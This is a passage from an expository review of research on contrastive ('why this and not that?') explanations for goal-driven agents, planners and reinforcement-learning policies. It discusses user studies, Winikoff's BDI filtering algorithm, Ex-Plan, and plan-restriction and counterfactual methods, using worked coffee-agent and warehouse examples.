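Small differences in wording can change which foil people have in mind. Hilton describes a 1989 study by McGill in which people explained a choice of university subject. Those asked "Why did your roommate choose chemistry?" tended to talk about the roommate, while those asked "Why did you choose chemistry?" tended to talk about chemistry. Psychologists had long treated this difference as a bias in how we see ourselves and others. McGill suggested that the first group was explaining why this person chose chemistry when others did not, while the second was explaining why the person chose chemistry and not another subject. Adding "in particular", as in "Why did you in particular choose chemistry?", greatly reduced the difference.

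Chin-Parker and Bradner found that changing the background context changed the style of explanation people produced, and argued that people infer the relevant contrast from the context. In a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, people explaining why an item belonged to one category implicitly referred to another category, and the choice of contrast affected what they learned. Neither study identifies the cues people use to arrive at a foil.

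In 2026 Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, tested three possible cues on 200 people. Each participant read 15 short scenes. In one set, Sally opens a window in a hot room, and someone asks why. The questioner could be wondering why Frank didn't open it, why Sally didn't leave it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. One group of participants chose what the questioner meant. Three other groups chose from the corresponding events, and their choices correlated with the first group's to different degrees:

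| What the group judged | Correlation with the foil chosen |
|---|---|
| What could happen next (before learning what did) | 0.58 |
| What was closest to what happened | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead | 0.82 |

People therefore seem to choose the alternative that looks most likely in hindsight. The experiment cannot show that why-questions always have a foil, because all three interpretations that participants could choose from included one. Participants had no option to answer that the questioner simply wanted to know why Sally opened the window.

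Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. People's hindsight judgements accounted for 67% of the variation in their choices of foil, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2 and almost none for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Developers have released stronger models since, but an agent that uses a language model to guess the foil may not guess the way its users would.

### Beliefs, desires and valuings

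People also have expectations about what an explanation of behaviour will mention. Miller describes a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes. Viewers described the shapes as if they had intentions and emotions. Miller also cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that, because people assign human traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour.

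In Malle's account, how people explain behaviour depends on whether it was deliberate. If somebody slips, people just give a cause, such as a wet floor. For a deliberate act, they mostly give the person's reasons, which are beliefs, desires and valuings. They may also mention what lies behind those reasons, such as the person's upbringing, or what made the action possible. For the coffee agent, "My programmer is a coffee snob" would be part of what lies behind its preference for good coffee.

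This is a good reason to describe agents in terms of beliefs, desires and valuings, but it is not evidence for contrastive explanations, since a full explanation can list all of an agent's reasons and a contrastive one can select from the same list.

### Questions about plans

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected questions about automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. They concluded that the vast majority of these questions were contrastive.

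The 15 participants had no background in planning. They read detailed descriptions of three problems and watched an animation of a plan for each. The problems were, in order, a family crossing a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. Participants then watched each animation again and wrote down questions until they had no more. They could ask anything about the first animation, but the instructions for the other two limited them to questions about decisions or actions in the plan. This restriction probably did not create the preference for "why", since 65 of the 67 questions about the first animation were why-questions.

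Krarup and colleagues class 157 of the 168 questions as contrastive, of which 151 were about specific decisions in the plan. However, 157 is simply the number of why-questions, including "Why did the pink square change to green?", which was about the animation software. Their statistical test compared the numbers of "why", "how" and "what" questions, so it supports the conclusion that people mostly asked why, but doesn't test whether they had a foil in mind.

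The breakdown by type is more informative:

| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why this action and not another specific action? | 35 |
| Why was this action in the plan, or missing from it? | 92 |
| Why at this time, or in this order? | 24 |
| Why-questions about something other than the plan | 6 |
| "What" and "how" questions | 11 |

Only the 35 questions in the first row, about a fifth of the total, named another action that the participant had expected. One person asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. For the 92 questions in the second row, the foil was the opposite of what happened. Krarup and colleagues counted a question in this row if the participant stated that opposite or if the researchers read it into the question, and they do not give separate figures for the two cases. The questions about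 time and order fall between these two rows, since "Why before?" at least suggests "and not after?".

Other studies found fewer why-questions. Krarup and colleagues mention a 2018 study in which people assessed an agent that played the strategy game *StarCraft*. Over 70% of their questions were "what" questions, mostly to uncover hidden information about the game. In a 2009 study, people operating an unfamiliar tool mostly asked for definitions. Krarup's participants already had a detailed description of each problem and could see the whole plan, so they had less need to ask what was going on.

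### Questions about products and vehicles

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM about the AI products they worked on, most of which supported analysis or decisions. The interviews produced 170 questions that users ask or might ask. The designers often ranked understanding a particular output as users' top need, and users tended to ask about an output when it surprised them. Liao and colleagues infer from this that users are implicitly asking why the expected result did not occur.

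That may well be right, but they got the idea from Miller's survey (not the Miller who was one of the interviewers), so they don't provide independent support for it. They also put "why" and "why not" on the same card, so the ranking does not separate them. Only three of the questions were about what would happen if something were different, but users may not ask for a type of explanation they have never seen. One designer complained that a tool could attribute poor predicted sales to a pair of trousers being boot cut, but didn't show whether a skinny cut would do any better.

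*What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, Robert and Banovic, 2025) collected questions directly from potential users. In 2022, seventeen people watched half-minute driving videos, some showing a crash or near miss. The drivers were human, but participants believed they were watching an autonomous vehicle. They could then type questions to the car, and a hidden researcher typed the replies.

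They asked over 300 questions, many of which had little to do with contrast. Almost a quarter were about repairing trust after something had gone wrong ("Was anyone hurt?"), and a similar share were about what such vehicles can do and how they work. Questions that challenged the car's decisions made up 18.5%. Molaei and colleagues see a desire for contrastive explanations in some of these, such as "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" But explicit "why not" questions were much less common than "why", "what" and "how" questions.

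One conversation suggests that counting questions by their form can also miss contrasts. A participant asked why the car had moved into the centre lane and was told that it was avoiding a vehicle behind. A few questions later, the same person asked whether it could have moved into the right lane instead, and was told that another car was approaching in that lane. This second answer is as good a contrastive explanation as "Ann was out", but the participant got it by asking a yes-or-no question.

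### Are all why-questions contrastive?

Every why-question has a possible foil, because any event could have failed to happen. Merhout and Inclezan use this kind of foil when they interpret "Why did the vehicle drive down road A?" as asking why it did so instead of not driving down road A. On this reading, all why-questions are contrastive, but that doesn't help much in deciding what to leave out of an explanation. If the coffee agent must explain why it went to the shop rather than not going to the shop, the foil includes going to the office, going to the kitchen and staying where it was. Explaining why it did none of these may take most of the full account.

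The claim that people ask contrastive questions is more useful if it means that they have a specific alternative in mind, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Only about a fifth of the questions in Krarup's study named another action. Some of the other participants may have had one in mind without writing it down, as Besch and Gerstenberg's results suggest, but others may just have found an action odd. The comparisons in Hilton and Slugoski's experiments were with what is normal, and a user can notice that something is abnormal without working out what the agent should have done.

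Some "why" talk may not be a request for a cause. Antaki and Leudar (1992), in *Explaining in conversation*, analysed one ordinary conversation and found that most of what looked like causal explanation was people backing up their claims. One conversation is limited evidence, but some of the questions to the car also read more like accusations. Someone who asks what took it so long to stop may want an admission of fault, which a full or contrastive explanation may not contain.

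It seems reasonable for an agent to treat a why-question as contrastive when the user names a foil or has an obvious expectation. Otherwise, the agent could ask what the user expected, or give a longer answer and let the user follow up. Molaei's participants asked an average of three or four follow-up questions for each main question.

### What people ask and what helps them

Even if every user asked for a contrast, they might not need one. Krarup and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami in which answers to "why" and "why not" questions improved understanding more than answers to "how" and "what if" questions. But Molaei and colleagues ran a second experiment in 2023, with 83 new participants, and found that answering people's own questions is not always enough.

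All participants watched videos of crashes and near misses, then took a quiz about each incident. Before the quiz, one group got no explanation, another read a fixed account of what had happened and why, a third could question a language model that had the facts of the incident, and a fourth got both the account and the model. The median score was 56.7 with no explanation and 58.3 for those who could only ask questions, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both groups that read the fixed account had a median of 65.1.

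About 95% of the model's answers about the incidents were correct, so wrong answers were not the main problem. But only 42% of the questions from the group without the fixed account were about the incident, so many of the facts in the quiz never came up. The quiz favoured the fixed account because Molaei and colleagues based both on the same expert notes. It also tested knowledge of the whole incident, including details that a passenger puzzled by one manoeuvre might have no reason to ask about.

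## How does a goal-driven agent cut its full account down to a contrastive one?

Winikoff's algorithm for BDI agents uses the contrastive question to filter the full account. The agent collects its reasons for the action, as it would for a plain why-question, then keeps only those that should help explain why it did not do the foil the user named. Winikoff knew of no earlier method that gave contrastive explanations of a BDI agent's actions. The closest was *Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents* (2023), which deals with how an agent selects its goals.

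The filter works well when the fact and the foil are two ways of carrying out the same plan, but it may remove nothing when they belong to different plans.

### Collecting the full account

The algorithm needs the agent's goal-plan tree, the trace of its actions, and a record of which conditions held when the agent made each choice. Some goals require the agent to do everything below them, in a fixed order or in any order. Others are choices, which require only one of the options below them. In the coffee tree, "get coffee" and "get a staff card" are choices, while "get kitchen coffee" is a sequence that begins with getting the staff card.

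Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. It has money and could have borrowed a colleague's card, but Ann is out. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

The *desires* in the full account are the goals above the action in the tree. The algorithm omits any goal that is a choice, because the option below it is more specific. This leaves one desire, for kitchen coffee.

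*Beliefs* enter the account in three ways. The algorithm first adds the preconditions of the action and of every action before it in the trace, skipping any that an earlier step was bound to bring about. For example, an agent has to be at the shop to get coffee there, but walking to the shop ensures that it is. The only precondition added in this case is that the agent has its own card. The algorithm then adds the conditions attached to the action and to the goals above it, which contributes the belief that a staff card is available. Finally, at each choice above the action, it adds the failed condition of every option that was unavailable. Ann's absence is included because it ruled out the office.

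At each choice, the algorithm adds *valuings*, which are preferences for the option the agent took over every other option it could have taken. The agent therefore prefers its own card to a colleague's and kitchen coffee to shop coffee, which brings the total to six factors.

The algorithm infers the agent's preferences from its choices, treating any option the agent could have taken but did not as one it valued less. This is why the explanation includes a preference for kitchen coffee, even though Jo most wanted good coffee. Such a valuing reports the choice without giving a reason for it. Winikoff points out that designers can add the reasons by recording each option's effects in the tree, as the 2021 method did with the quality, cost and distance of each source of coffee. With this information, Winikoff and colleagues could generate the explanation that the agent chose the kitchen, despite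 its poorer coffee, because it was cheaper and closer than the shop.

The choices in the coffee tree are free choices, but Winikoff also allows two other kinds. In an *ordered* choice, the agent takes the first option whose condition holds, so the full account includes only the failed conditions of earlier options. In an *exclusive* choice, no two options can be available together, so the condition on the option taken implies that the other conditions failed, and the account leaves them out. Neither kind produces valuings, because the agent never has to weigh one available option against another.

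### What the foil removes

To answer a contrastive question, the algorithm finds the *closest common ancestor* of the fact and the foil, which is the lowest goal in the tree that is above both of them. This is where the agent's choice between them took place. For free choices, the two definitions compare as follows, where X is the fact and F is the foil:

| Type of factor | Full account of X | Answer to "Why X instead of F?" |
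|---|---|---|
| Desires | Goals above X, except choices | Only those that are not also above F |
| Preconditions | Those of X and of all earlier actions | Those of X |
| Conditions on the path | Those on X and on everything above it | Those on X, and on whatever is above X but not above F |
| Excluded options | Failed conditions at every choice above X | Failed conditions at choices above X but not above F, and at the closest common ancestor |
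| Valuings | Preferences at every choice above X | Preferences at choices above X but not above F, and at the closest common ancestor |

Most of the removals follow from the idea that a goal above both actions cannot explain why the agent did one and not the other, because the agent would have been pursuing that goal either way. The same is true of a condition attached to that goal. The closest common ancestor is also above both actions, but Winikoff makes an exception for the excluded options and valuings found there, since they concern the choice itself.

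The agent leaves out preconditions of earlier actions for another reason, which Winikoff takes from Grice's maxims. Someone who asks about X implies that X was the first thing the agent did that they did not expect. They presumably accept everything before X, so the agent need not explain how it reached X.

Now suppose the question is, "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" The closest common ancestor of the two actions is the goal of getting a staff card. Everything higher in the tree is above both actions, so the algorithm drops the desire for kitchen coffee, the availability of a staff card, Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen over shop. The two remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it prefers using its own card to a colleague's.

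Lipton's difference condition might allow only the preference. The agent had its own card but could equally have got a colleague's, so the preconditions of the two options may not count as a difference. Winikoff keeps the precondition because it is still relevant to why the agent could do X. The extra factor does little harm in such a short answer, and it may help a listener who did not know that the agent had a card.

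### When the foil belongs to another plan

Someone who knows that the agent has money might instead ask, "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?" Winikoff does not work through this question, but the formal definition settles the answer. The closest common ancestor is now "get coffee", at the top of the tree. Nothing is above it, and getting the card was the agent's first action, so there are no shared goals, shared conditions or earlier preconditions to remove. All six factors survive:

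| Factor | Full account | Instead of a colleague's card | Instead of the shop | Instead of Ann's office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I want kitchen coffee | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| I have my own card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A staff card is available | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ann is out | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| I prefer my own card to a colleague's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
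| **Total** | **6** | **2** | **6** | **6** |

Two of these factors have nothing to do with the shop. Ann's absence explains why the agent did not go to her office. It remains in the explanation because the algorithm keeps the failed condition of every option at the closest common ancestor, whether or not the foil belongs to that option. The preference for the agent's own card explains how the agent went about getting kitchen coffee, but the agent would still not have gone to the shop if it had preferred a colleague's card. This preference remains because the choice of card is above the fact but not above the foil.

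The answer is also the same whether the user asks about the shop or about Ann's office. For the office, Ann's absence is relevant and the preference for the kitchen over the shop is irrelevant. The user has to work out which factor is relevant, although naming a foil was meant to avoid this.

The explanation of the coffee agent's trip to the shop has the same problem. "Ann was out" would be enough to explain why the agent did not go to her office, but the algorithm gives the full account of the trip, which has four factors: the agent wanted shop coffee, it had money, Ann was out, and it prefers shop coffee to kitchen coffee.

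How much the filter removes therefore depends on where the foil branches off. A near foil, such as a colleague's card, shares most of its ancestors with the fact, so the filter removes a lot. A distant foil branches off near the top and shares few, so the answer stays long. Miller's bee and spider also needed a long answer, but they differed in every feature, whereas Ann's absence does not distinguish the kitchen from the shop.

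Users probably raise a near foil when they are confused about how the agent carried out its plan, and a distant one when they are confused about why it had that plan at all. A user who thinks the agent is doing the wrong thing entirely is likely to have a distant foil in mind, and will get the longest answer. The coffee tree may be an unfavourable case for contrastive answers, since it is small and has only two levels of choice. Winikoff found that on 1,000 randomly generated trees, contrastive answers were typically much shorter than full accounts when the full accounts were long.

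The definition is stricter about ordered choices. Suppose the agent always tries the office first, then the kitchen, then the shop. At the closest common ancestor, the algorithm keeps only the failed conditions from the foil's place in the order up to the fact's. Ann's absence stays in the answer about the office, where it is relevant, but drops out of the answer about the shop, because the agent would have tried the kitchen before the shop anyway. Free choices have no such rule. One that kept only the foil's own option at the closest common ancestor would also remove Ann's absence from the answer about the shop.

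A follow-up paper, *AgentSpeaX* by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, describes the filter as if it already had such a rule. The paper adapts the method to programs in AgentSpeak, a language for writing BDI agents. It says that a contrastive answer leaves out factors that would support the foil equally well, and keeps only those contrastive beliefs and valuings that concern alternatives relevant to the foil. This would remove both stray factors from the answer about the shop. However, *AgentSpeaX* gives no formula for this step and refers readers to the 2026 definition for details, which keeps both factors.

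### Which foils are valid

Some foils make no sense for a given fact. Winikoff's informal test is that a valid foil is something the agent did not do but could have done in place of the fact. Checking this directly would mean searching through the possible traces for one in which the agent does the foil instead. Winikoff uses a simpler test that needs only the tree:

1. The closest common ancestor of the fact and the foil must be a choice.
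2. The fact must be a possible first action of the option it belongs to.
3. The foil must be a possible first action of a different option.

By this test, getting one's own card has three valid foils: getting a colleague's card, going to the office and going to the shop. Paying at the shop is not valid because the agent would have to walk there first, and going to the kitchen is not valid because it comes later in the same sequence and the agent did both. Going to the office is valid even though Ann was out, since the test does not depend on whether the foil's conditions held. This makes sense because a user may ask about an option without knowing that something had ruled it out.

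The test also excludes some reasonable questions. Suppose a user does not see the agent get its card and first notices it walking to the kitchen. "Why did you go to the kitchen rather than the shop?" seems a good question, but going to the kitchen is not the first action of the kitchen plan, so it has no valid foils. In Winikoff's terms, the agent had already made the decision when it got the card, so the user should have asked about that. The Gricean assumption that users ask about the first unexpected action works only if they saw what came before it.

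The contrastive formula can still produce an answer for this pair, since it does not depend on the validity test. The full account of going to the kitchen has five factors:

- I want kitchen coffee.
- I have my own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann is out.
- I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

With the shop as the foil, the algorithm removes the belief that the agent has its own card, because it was a precondition of an earlier action. The preference about whose card to use does not appear either, because the choice of card is not above the walk to the kitchen. The answer to this "invalid" question has four factors, two fewer than the answer to the valid question about the card and the shop, and only Ann's absence is clearly irrelevant. An agent might do better to accept the question, or to tell the user when it made the decision.

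### When the user does not name a foil

If a question seems contrastive but doesn't state the foil, Winikoff's algorithm works out the answer for every valid foil and combines the answers. It leaves out a factor only if none of them includes it. The combined answer is the union of E(X/f) for every f in vf(X), where vf(X) is the set of valid foils for X and E(X/f) is the set of factors that explains X instead of f.

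This is cautious because the agent includes every factor it would have given for whichever valid foil the user has in mind. But for the agent's own card, the answers for the three valid foils have two, six and six factors, and their union is all six, so the agent gives the full account even though it treats the question as contrastive. The combined answer is always at least as long as the longest answer for any single foil, so one distant foil makes it long even when the answers for all the near foils are short.

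The method should do better with choices in the middle of a plan. Suppose the agent could pay at the shop in cash or by card. Paying is not the first action of the shop plan, so the kitchen and the office would supply no valid foils. The question "Why did you pay in cash?" would have only one foil, paying by card, so the answer could leave out everything about why the agent was at the shop.

The combined answer can also be empty. Going to the kitchen has no valid foils, so there are no answers to combine, and the definition, read literally, gives no explanation for an action whose full account has five factors. A working system would presumably return the full account in such cases, as the prototype explainer in *AgentSpeaX* does for every question without a foil. When asked why a cleaning robot picked up some garbage, it returned eight factors in the excerpt shown, five of which were desires.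 The answer was also redundant, listing both that there was garbage at the robot's location and that the condition "no garbage" had failed there.

An agent would give shorter answers if it guessed the most likely foil, but Besch and Gerstenberg's results suggest that a program may not guess the way people do. Winikoff recommends making sure the foil matches what the user expected, for example by having the user state it.

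### Ex-Plan: finding what blocked the foil

Davies and Esfandiari's method, Ex-Plan, starts from the foil. It works out what the foil would have required that the actual plan did not, then searches the agent's log for the event that made this unavailable. It also works with AgentSpeak programs, in which each plan has preconditions (a trigger and a set of conditions) and a list of steps.

The owner of their household robot asks why it ordered beer online rather than getting one from the fridge. Ex-Plan answers as follows:

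1. It finds the plan that produced the order. This plan requires the robot to have the goal of bringing its owner a beer, to be at the fridge, and to believe that the fridge has no beer.
2. It searches the robot's program for plans that include getting a beer. There is one, which requires the same goal, being at the fridge, not already holding a beer, and believing that the fridge has beer.
3. It subtracts the actual plan's preconditions from the foil plan's. The goal and the location cancel out.
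4. It looks back through the log for the last event that left a remaining condition unmet before the robot chose its plan. This is the moment when the robot stopped believing that there was beer in the fridge.
5. It reports that event, the selection of the ordering plan and the order itself.

Davies and Esfandiari write that the subtraction leaves only the availability of beer. According to their program listing, it also leaves the condition that the robot is not already holding a beer. The robot was not holding one, so this condition was met. The mistake should not affect the answer, because the log contains no event that made the condition false.

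The log shows that the robot still expected to find a beer in the fridge when it set off, which a list of factors would leave out. "There was no beer" would accurately explain the order, but the owner would still wonder why the robot had gone to the fridge.

Davies and Esfandiari argue that Winikoff's method would often reach a similar conclusion. They say its filter would remove the robot's location because both plans require it, leaving only the lack of beer. This seems to credit the filter with too much, because it selects conditions by their position in the tree, not by their content. If each plan is a separate branch, being at the fridge is a condition on the branch the robot took, so the filter keeps it even though the other branch has the same condition. Getting a beer would also not be a valid foil, because the robot has to open the fridge first. Ex-Plan's subtraction compares the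 conditions themselves, so it removes any that the two plans share, wherever they appear.

This comparison also gives a better answer about Ann. If the coffee agent goes to the shop and the foil is her office, the two plans have the same goal but different conditions. The shop plan requires money, and the office plan requires Ann to be in. The subtraction leaves only Ann's presence, and the log records when the agent learned that she had gone out. Ex-Plan therefore gives only this factor, whereas Winikoff's formula gives it along with three others.

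It can do so only if the log contains the event that removed the relevant belief. If the agent had never believed that Ann was in, a search for that event would find nothing, even though her absence would still have ruled out the office. Davies and Esfandiari mention a related difficulty with beliefs that an agent infers from other beliefs using rules. Such a belief can become false without any change to it appearing in the log.

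The blocking event can also nearly restate the action. In another example, a car turns left at an intersection where it usually turns right. The condition that differs is that the car's chosen route goes right, and the blocking event is the removal of that choice from the car's beliefs. The car actually turned left because it had received a report of heavy traffic to the right. Ex-Plan can extend its answer back to earlier events only if the log has enough information to connect them. Otherwise, the passenger learns only that the car turned left because it was no longer planning to turn right.

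Davies and Esfandiari tested Ex-Plan on three small programs, for the beer robot, the car, and a cleaning robot that skips a crowded dining room. They asked one question about each program, and no users judged the answers. The tests therefore show that the method can find the relevant events, but not that people find the answers useful.

### When nothing blocked the foil

In all three of these programs, something had made the foil impossible, but often an agent could have done either thing. Suppose the coffee agent gets its own card rather than a colleague's, even though a colleague was available, as the foil plan requires. Ex-Plan would identify this requirement as a difference between the plans, but it would have nothing to report because it would find no event that made the requirement false. Winikoff's answer is that the agent prefers its own card, so the user at least learns that the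 agent had a choice.

Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge this limit. They write that if both plans were applicable, the contrast would also depend on how the agent's software selects between them, and Ex-Plan would need a record of why the software chose one. They also assume that the two plans are alternatives at the same decision point. They say the method is incomplete for questions like the one about the card and the shop, where one plan is a step within a larger plan and the other replaces that larger plan. Both methods therefore have trouble with distant foils, though for different reasons. Ex-Plan also cannot handle an unstated foil, because it has no equivalent of Winikoff's list of valid foils.

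Some systems choose between applicable plans simply by their order in the program. *AgentSpeaX* explains that Jason, a widely used version of AgentSpeak, runs the first plan whose conditions hold. An agent whose program lists "use my own card" before "borrow a card" will always use its own card if it has one. This is an ordered choice, so Winikoff's definition gives no valuing, and the answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" is just "I had my own card." That answer is sufficient only for a listener who knows that the agent tries its own card first. Anyone else could reasonably reply that a colleague's card was available too.

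## How do planners and learned policies answer "why this and not that"?

Winikoff's method and Ex-Plan both explain why an agent did not do the foil by examining its program, which a programmer wrote in terms of goals, plans and conditions. Planners and learned policies usually contain no such program. A planner finds its plan by searching, and a learned policy is often a neural network whose weights come from training. Either may have no record of why it did not choose the alternative a user has in mind, and may never have considered it.

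Most methods for these agents therefore construct the foil, work out what would have happened, and compare that with what the agent did. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) places "Why did I do this instead of that?" on the highest of Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning, imagining, which is above seeing and doing. These methods usually answer contrastive questions with counterfactual explanations.

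### Solving the problem again with the foil in it

A full explanation of a plan would have to show that it works, by tracing how each action makes later ones possible until the goal is reached. It would also have to show that the plan is a good one, which in principle means comparing it with every other plan. Krarup and colleagues treat these as separate problems. Comparing every plan is infeasible for most realistic tasks, since planners have limited time and memory and often return a plan that is valid but not the best. A foil makes the second problem manageable because the user wants only one comparison.

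Their method has five steps:

1. The user asks, for example, why the plan does not include a certain action.
2. The system turns the question into a constraint, φ. In this case, φ is that the plan must include the action.
3. It adds φ to the original planning problem, Π, to get a restricted problem, Π × φ. Any plan that solves the restricted problem also solves the original one.
4. The same planner solves the restricted problem.
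5. The system shows the two plans side by side, with their costs and with the differences in colour.

The user can then ask about the new plan, which adds another constraint, and so on.

The running example is a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. Pallet 1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must set up a shelf before anyone can store a pallet there, and it can't do this while carrying a pallet. The robots can't be at the same shelf at once. A plan is better the less time it takes.

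In the original plan, Tom sets up shelves 6 and 1 while Jerry delivers both pallets. A user might notice that Tom visits shelf 6 early on, when pallet 2 is sitting there, and ask why Tom doesn't load it. The system makes "Tom has loaded pallet 2 at shelf 6" an extra goal and runs the planner again:

| | Original plan | Plan in which Tom loads pallet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pallet 1 | Jerry delivers it by 12.502 | Jerry delivers it by 23.502 |
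| Pallet 2 | Jerry delivers it by 20.003 | Tom delivers it by 20.501 |
| **Total cost** | **20.003** | **23.502** |

The foil costs 3.499 more, which is surprising because sharing the deliveries looks as if it should save time. To see why it doesn't, users have to look at the timetable rather than the two totals. Tom has to set up shelf 1 with nothing in hand, go back to shelf 6 for the pallet and then return to shelf 1. Meanwhile, Jerry waits at shelf 5 with pallet 1 for about 11 units of time, until Tom has finished with shelf 6. The display highlights the actions that differ, but Krarup and colleagues leave users to work out how those differences affect the cost.

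The comparison also differs from "Ann was out", which the coffee agent believed when it chose the shop. The warehouse planner produced the second plan only because somebody asked, so the extra 3.499 justifies the original plan after the fact and need not have played any part in choosing it.

Sometimes the comparison fails to justify the planner's choice. Krarup and colleagues also put randomly generated questions to the system about standard planning problems, and on the harder problems the restricted problem often had a better solution than the planner's original plan. In one case, replacing a single action cut 84.83 from a plan cost of 256.171. The right answer to "Why this rather than that?" is then that the planner missed a better plan, and Krarup and colleagues recommend admitting it.

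The planner also found no plan in the time allowed for 86 of the 840 restricted problems. It failed most often on questions about why an action was in the plan at all (30 of 120), the type people had asked most in the earlier study. The planner may have run out of time, so a failure doesn't show that the foil is impossible. The system reports only that it obtained no plan.

A plan can also satisfy the constraint without doing what the user had in mind. When the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner returns a plan in which Tom sets it up but nobody uses it, and the rest is much the same as before. The user learns how much a pointless detour worsens the plan, but not whether there is a good plan that uses the shelf.

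To test the whole system, Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers, mostly students, engineers, software developers or researchers, to explore the warehouse plan until they felt they understood it. Everyone could ask questions and see the resulting plan next to the original. Ten people also saw the costs and the highlighted differences. These ten gave a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the other ten, and asked more questions (5.1 on average, compared with 3.7).

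Both groups saw a contrasting plan, so the study shows that people like help with the comparison but doesn't test whether they like contrast itself. It also didn't test what they had understood. The reported p-value is about one in ten million, which is remarkably low for 20 people, probably because the test counted each answer on the scale separately. In their comments, some participants in the highlighting group still wanted reasons. One expected a good explanation to show "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided", and another wanted a sentence instead of two timetables.

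### Supplying the detail the user is missing

Krarup and colleagues assume very little about the user's beliefs beyond a shared vocabulary of actions and objects. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, assume more and can therefore give a more direct answer. They treat the user's picture of the problem as an abstraction of the planner's, with some details left out. The foil is a plan that would work in this simplified version, and the explanation is a small set of missing details that, once restored, show why the foil fails.

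In the warehouse, a user might ask why Tom doesn't pick up pallet 2 on the first visit to shelf 6 and take it straight to shelf 1. The only obstacle is that a robot has to set up shelf 1 first and can't do so while carrying a pallet, so the explanation can leave out the travel times and the rule about two robots at one shelf. A full account would include the planner's entire model, most of which the user already knows or doesn't need.

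The system can do this without knowing exactly which details the user lacks, because the foil gives a clue. Someone who knew about setting up shelves would be unlikely to propose that plan. Miller's more general definition also allows explanations of this kind. However, the method works only if the user's model is incomplete. A user who wrongly believes that Tom can carry two pallets has added a false detail to it, which restoring missing details may not correct.

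### Explaining by trade-offs

In the warehouse only time matters, so the faster plan is better. Many agents have several objectives, so neither plan is necessarily better overall. Krarup and colleagues suggest that the explanation should then identify how the differences between the plans affect each objective.

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) has the agent choose the foils itself. The agent looks for alternatives that would do better on at least one objective, and describes how much worse each would do on the others. The coffee agent might say that it could have saved money by going to the kitchen, but that the saving was not worth the worse coffee. In an experiment with a navigating robot, such explanations improved people's understanding of the robot's trade-offs and their confidence in that understanding.

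A full account would list every option with its value on every objective. The agent describes only the few alternatives that were serious competitors, so it doesn't have to guess what the user expected. But it judges which alternatives were serious by its own objectives. If a user is annoyed that the agent walked past a colleague without saying hello, and politeness isn't one of those objectives, no trade-off the agent can describe will address the complaint.

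### What would have happened under another policy

Learned policies have no single obvious full account. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, pooled three surveys of work on explaining agents that learn from rewards, and sorted the papers by what they set out to explain:

| What the papers explain | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| The whole policy | 192 |
| A single action | 105 |
| How training produced the policy | 17 |
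| One sequence of actions | 11 |
| What the agent is trying to achieve | 3 |

A policy, a single action and the training process could each have their own full explanation. For a policy, it would give the action in every state, as in Narayanan's experiment. For a single action, it might trace every link from the action to the reward. For training, it would have to cover all the experience that shaped the policy.

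*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) explains an agent's actions by their consequences. The system turns the user's foil into a second policy by modifying the agent's own policy to favour the actions the user proposed. It then simulates both policies, translates the results into terms the user knows, and reports the consequences that differ.

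Suppose a coffee robot learned its route by trial and error. The full set of consequences it expects from going to the shop might include leaving the building, spending money, getting coffee and being back by ten. To explain why it didn't go to Ann's office instead, the robot can leave out being back by ten if the office would also have allowed that, and say that the office would probably have meant a locked door and no coffee. COViz, a related method, shows the two outcomes as video. The accuracy of the explanation depends on the accuracy of the simulation. The explanation also treats the consequences as the reason for the action, which is reasonable if the policy has learned to predict them well, but a badly trained robot may go to the shop only because it rarely tried the office. In a pilot survey, people tended to favour explanations of the policy over explanations of single actions.

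### Causal chains

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives more detail on how an action leads to its consequences. It uses a causal graph of the agent's world, in which the links between variables depend on the agent's action. People draw the graph, and the system learns the strength of the links from the agent's experience.

To explain why the agent did action A, the system gives a "minimally complete" explanation, the two ends of the causal chain that A starts. To explain why the agent did not do B, it calculates the chain that B would have started and reports where the two chains differ. An agent playing the strategy game *StarCraft II* might explain that it is building a supply depot and not a barracks because it needs more depots to destroy enemy units and buildings later.

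Madumal and colleagues showed 120 people agents playing this game. Explanations from the causal model helped people predict an agent's actions more than two baselines did, and people found them more satisfying. The study compared causal chains with simpler explanations or none, so it can't separate the benefit of the contrast from the benefit of knowing how the game's parts affect one another.

Krarup and colleagues object that the answer to the plain why-question is more of a justification than an explanation. It shows that A contributes to the goal, but B may contribute too, so it doesn't explain why the agent chose A. The "why not" answer handles this better because it includes what B would have done. But someone has to know in advance which variables could matter, because the two chains will look the same if the graph lacks the variable that separates A from B.

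### Explaining a habit

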